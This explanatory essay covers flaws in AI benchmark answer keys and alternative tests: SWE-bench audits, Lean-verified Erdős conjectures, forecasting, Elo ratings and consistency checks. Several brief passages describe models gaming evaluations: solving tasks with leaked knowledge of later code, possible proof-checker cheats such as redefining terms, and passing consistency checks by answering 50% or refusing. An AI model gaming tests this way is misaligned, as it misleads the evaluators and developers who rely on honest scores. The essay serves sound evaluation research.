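The reviewers should not know which items are in dispute, or they may examine those more critically than the rest. The organisers can mix disputed and undisputed items and show two unlabelled answers for each. For an undisputed item, they would have to add a plausible wrong answer, since showing only one answer would reveal that the item was not in dispute.

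Reviewing a sample of the agreements does not correct the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers share a misconception with the key writer and the model, they will approve the wrong answer in the sample too. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues want more research on whether sampling the agreements removes enough of the bias when the test used to settle disagreements is imperfect.

Evaluators should publish the old and new scores side by side, with the number of points each model gained and lost. In the example, they could report 91.5% with the original key and an estimated 93.6% after review, and list the changed items with reasons. Keeping the old version available, as Epoch AI does with FrontierMath, lets others check whether a higher score comes from a better model or from a corrected test.

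## Tests that do not depend on a human-written answer

Reviewers can repair an answer key only with answers they can confirm. Some tests need no stored answer, because a computer can check a proof, a match has a winner, and an election has a result. These tests avoid some problems of answer keys but have others.

| Test | What settles the result | Top of the scale | New sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
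| Running the model's code | The program's behaviour on chosen inputs | 100% | Software tests that are too strict or too lax |
| Formal proof of an open problem | Logic | Every problem solved | Mistranslated problems, or good ideas that the model cannot formalise |
| Physical measurement | The material world | Often none | Noise, or measuring the wrong thing |
| Forecasts | Later events | Perfect foresight, which nobody can reach | Luck, leaked outcomes, vague questions |
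| Head-to-head play | The rules of the game | No maximum rating | Results that depend on the opponents |
| Consistency checks | Logical relations between answers | No contradictions found | False answers that agree with each other |

### Running code

A programming benchmark seems to need no answer key, because a computer can run the model's code to test whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 tasks based on problem reports from open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. These tests check that the problem is fixed and that everything else still works.

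The tests in SWE-bench Verified came with programmers' own fixes, so they are also human-written answer keys. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description for at least 59.4% of the tasks, even though three experts had approved every task before the benchmark's release.

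In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict, requiring one particular implementation. One task was to make a tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which wasn't mentioned in the description, so a working solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

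About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. If they can't be passed without inside knowledge, the error ceiling for models that lack it is 83.6%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%. Some models had such knowledge. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had information about this parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

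The audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, so it would mostly have missed tests with the opposite fault, which accept wrong solutions. A test suite can cover only some possible inputs, so a program may pass every test and still fail on other inputs.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company later audited SWE-bench Pro and found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, again partly because of overly strict tests.

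### Proofs of unsolved problems

A proof checker does not need an answer key, so it can also grade solutions to problems that nobody has solved before. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs.

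A model could try to cheat, for instance by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial or by assuming what it is supposed to prove. A program called Comparator guards against this. It requires the statement and all its definitions to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof in a separate environment. Evaluators still have to trust this software and the translation of each conjecture into Lean. The translations of 50 conjectures came from a public library. AI translated the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that errors may remain.

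Five models each attempted the 68 conjectures once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more, but these do not count towards its score of 3%.

One of the three extra solutions settled a question from 1931 about sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set. Erdős conjectured that the largest of the n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists. A benchmark that used Erdős's opinion as its answer key would have marked this answer wrong, just as the imagined chess benchmark marked the perfect player wrong.

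A verified solution like this shows that a model has done something nobody was known to have done before, but the solution may not involve a deep new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may need only a small change to existing methods, one that everyone had missed.

A low score is weak evidence of a model's level, since most professional mathematicians would probably solve none of these problems in 72 hours. The four models that scored 0% may differ a lot in ability, but the test cannot measure the difference. This is a floor effect, the reverse of a ceiling effect. Scores also depend on the budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures in only one of three attempts each, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for its official run.

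Writing a proof in Lean is also a separate skill from finding one. An OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points in the plane, and the ordinary written proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. A model could find a correct argument and still exhaust its budget before it finished translating the argument into Lean.

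The supply of open problems is limited too. Epoch AI's tracking page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, 2026. Many of those solutions are in a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. To avoid contamination, Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before a model's training cutoff, but this makes the test smaller.

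Another approach avoids Lean by asking for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, like the factors of a large number. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has a separate checking program for each problem. These programs can also be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. Epoch AI also estimates that 10–40% of the problems in this set have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect solver could not reach 100%. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a mathematician has to confirm each accepted solution before it counts in the main results.

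### Physical results and open-ended tasks

Some answers can be checked by building what they describe. If a model designs a battery, engineers can make it and measure how long it lasts. Nobody has to know the best possible design, and a better battery gets a better result even if it outlasts every battery that people have designed. But measurements vary from one trial to the next, and engineers may measure the wrong quantity. For example, they may measure only how long the battery lasts in the laboratory, when it could catch fire in a car.

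There are cheaper tasks of the same kind in software. Epoch AI mentions AlgoTune, which measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs, and PostTrainBench, which measures how well it can train other models. The best human results can serve as a baseline on such tasks, and models can keep improving after they pass it.

### Future events

Nobody has the key to a question about next year's election, so a model cannot have memorised it and a key writer cannot have got it wrong. Evaluators usually ask for a probability and calculate the Brier score,

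B = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. They then average the scores over many questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

The best possible Brier score is 0, but reaching it would require certainty about every event. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can't expect to do better than 0.25 on its tosses. Chance therefore limits how well anyone can forecast, and nobody knows exactly where that limit is. A human baseline is easier to get, because forecasting websites record what people predicted before the outcome was known. Over enough questions, comparing a model's forecasts with theirs can show that the model is better, without anyone having to write an answer key.

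Evaluators must wait for the outcome before they can score a forecast. They can avoid the wait by asking about past events, but Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) warn in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that this is risky without clear information about what a model's training data contain. They also note that a stronger model can score worse than a weaker one simply because its training data end earlier.

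Even after an event, someone has to decide what happened. Paleka and colleagues generated 2,621 questions from news articles and had an AI search service determine the outcomes. They found an error rate below 5% in their own checks. That is low enough to compare most forecasters, but this test's key also has some errors.

### Head-to-head play

In a match, the rules determine the winner. Many games use the Elo system, which gives each player a rating R. The expected score of player A against player B, with a draw counting as half a win, is

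E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect about 76% of the points. If a new program beats today's best by the same margin, its rating will be about 200 points higher. There is no maximum rating, so evaluators can keep measuring progress long after programs surpass the best human players.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. If everyone's rating rose by 1,000 points, the predicted match results would stay the same. A rating shows how a player compares with the rest of the pool, but not how close it is to perfect play, so the top-rated player may still be weak. To compare models with people, evaluators have to include people in the matches or connect the two groups through shared opponents.

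A single rating also assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weak ones, which is not always true. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, cite research in which simple strategies designed to exploit a particular program's weaknesses defeated Go programs that play above human level. They also point out that matches measure a chess program's overall strength but do not show which of its moves were mistakes. A program can blunder and still win if its opponent fails to take advantage.

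### Contradictions that reveal an error

Fluri and colleagues looked for those individual mistakes by comparing a model's answers with each other. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so we can tell that at least one forecast is wrong without knowing Argentina's real chances.

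In general, an evaluator finds questions x₁, x₂, … whose true answers must satisfy some relation Q. If the model's answers f(x₁), f(x₂), … violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the evaluator cannot tell which from this comparison alone.

In 2023, researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. This rating should not change when a player makes the only legal move, or when the board is rotated by 90 degrees in a position with no pawns where castling is no longer possible.

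| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | Rating differed by more than 0.1 | Rating differed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | less than 0.01% |

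Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate. Letting the program examine eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

The language models of the time contradicted themselves far more often. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two probabilities summed to more than 20 percentage points away from 100% for 10.9% of the pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers instructed GPT-4 to consider both questions together, its failure rate fell to 2.9%, but its answers became slightly less consistent across rewordings of the same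 question.

A model can pass consistency checks without giving informative answers. If it assigns every event a probability of 50%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite always add up to 100%, and rewording the question doesn't change the answer. A model can also pass by refusing to answer. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) found that a score based only on consistency would have ranked Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, as the best on a set of logic problems, although it committed to an answer on only 7.4% of them.

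Consistency can still be a useful sign of accuracy in models that make a real attempt at forecasting. Paleka and colleagues measured contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For every forecaster they tested, fewer contradictions went with better Brier scores, and for some checks on conditional probabilities the correlation was above 0.9. But when they adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent only on the checks used for the adjustment, and they did not become more accurate. They also published 3,000 checks for questions that resolve in 2028, so evaluators can look for contradictions now and compare the results with outcomes later.

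Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on questions with calculated answers, which made it possible to measure consistency and accuracy separately. In one type of question, a model reads reports from several news sources, along with their track records, and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In separate conversations, it estimates the probability that one source is careful, and how likely the claim is if that source is careful or careless. Probability theory requires

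P(claim) = P(careful) × P(claim if careful) + P(careless) × P(claim if careless).

GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average gap between the two sides of this kind of equation, at 1.5 percentage points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.9. All seven models made larger errors on questions where their answers were inconsistent. This is partly mathematically necessary, since two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

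Consistent answers could still be wrong. On the log-odds scale that Potash uses, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 0.34 on average, about four times the average gap between its own estimates. Some of this error probably comes from descriptions such as "usually", which can stand for many different numbers. Even so, a consistency check alone would have made the model look much more accurate than it was.

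### More information from an existing key

An evaluator can also keep the answer key and ask each question more than once. A model that gets a question right on one attempt may get it wrong on the next, or on a slightly different version of the question.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to measure how reliably models answer very easy questions. Google DeepMind and other Google teams released the benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in families of four related ones. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered correctly on 96–98% of single tries, but they averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires a model to succeed consistently on all four prompts in a family.

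Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The lower figure is not necessarily evidence of a new weakness, but it matters to anyone who wants to use a model for many small steps without checking each one.

The stricter measure also separates models that had similar scores near the top of the scale. The top five were within about two points of each other on single tries, but their family scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. With only 136 families, each family score has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3.5 points, so the order of models with similar family scores is still uncertain.

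Wrong keys lower scores more under this measure, because one wrong key can make a whole family count as failed. If 5 of the 544 keys were wrong, each in a different family, the error ceiling would be 99.1% for single tries but 96.3% for families. Wrong keys are less of a worry here than on a test of graduate-level physics, because almost anyone can count the mugs and correct the key.

Like Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark selected prompts that models got wrong. At least one of five models had to make a mistake on each original prompt in four tries, and reviewers kept only prompts on which a failure would look absurd. The scores therefore do not show how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

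### What fixed keys still do well

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that the usual design for reasoning benchmarks was obsolete. That design calls for tasks that are short, text-based, easy to grade, and done better by experts than by models. Epoch recommended dropping at least one of these conditions. In one test, its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked which step of the manual first used each part. Top models scored only about 40%. The task is short and easy to grade, but it requires understanding pictures.

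Another option is to allow answers that are hard to grade and have the judges of an existing contest grade them. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. This method relies on human judgement, but the judges only have to recognise a good answer, not write one in advance. It takes time and money, since the judges have to grade a new set of answers for every new model.

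The argument is convincing for tests meant to find the limits of the best models, but weaker for comparing models well below those limits. Four models scored 0% on FrontierMath Erdős, so their scores could not be used to rank them, and the official run for GPT-6 Astra cost about $20,000. By contrast, Potash's 1,590 short questions with stored answers cost $4 to run on GPT-6.1 Sol and $70 on Grok 4.7, the most expensive of the seven models.

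Fixed keys also make results easy to repeat. A developer can give the same questions to a new version of a model every week and notice when it gets worse at chemistry. The key's errors are the same each time, so they rarely hide a drop of ten points. A company choosing between small models that score 45% and 60% does not need a test that is difficult for the best model.
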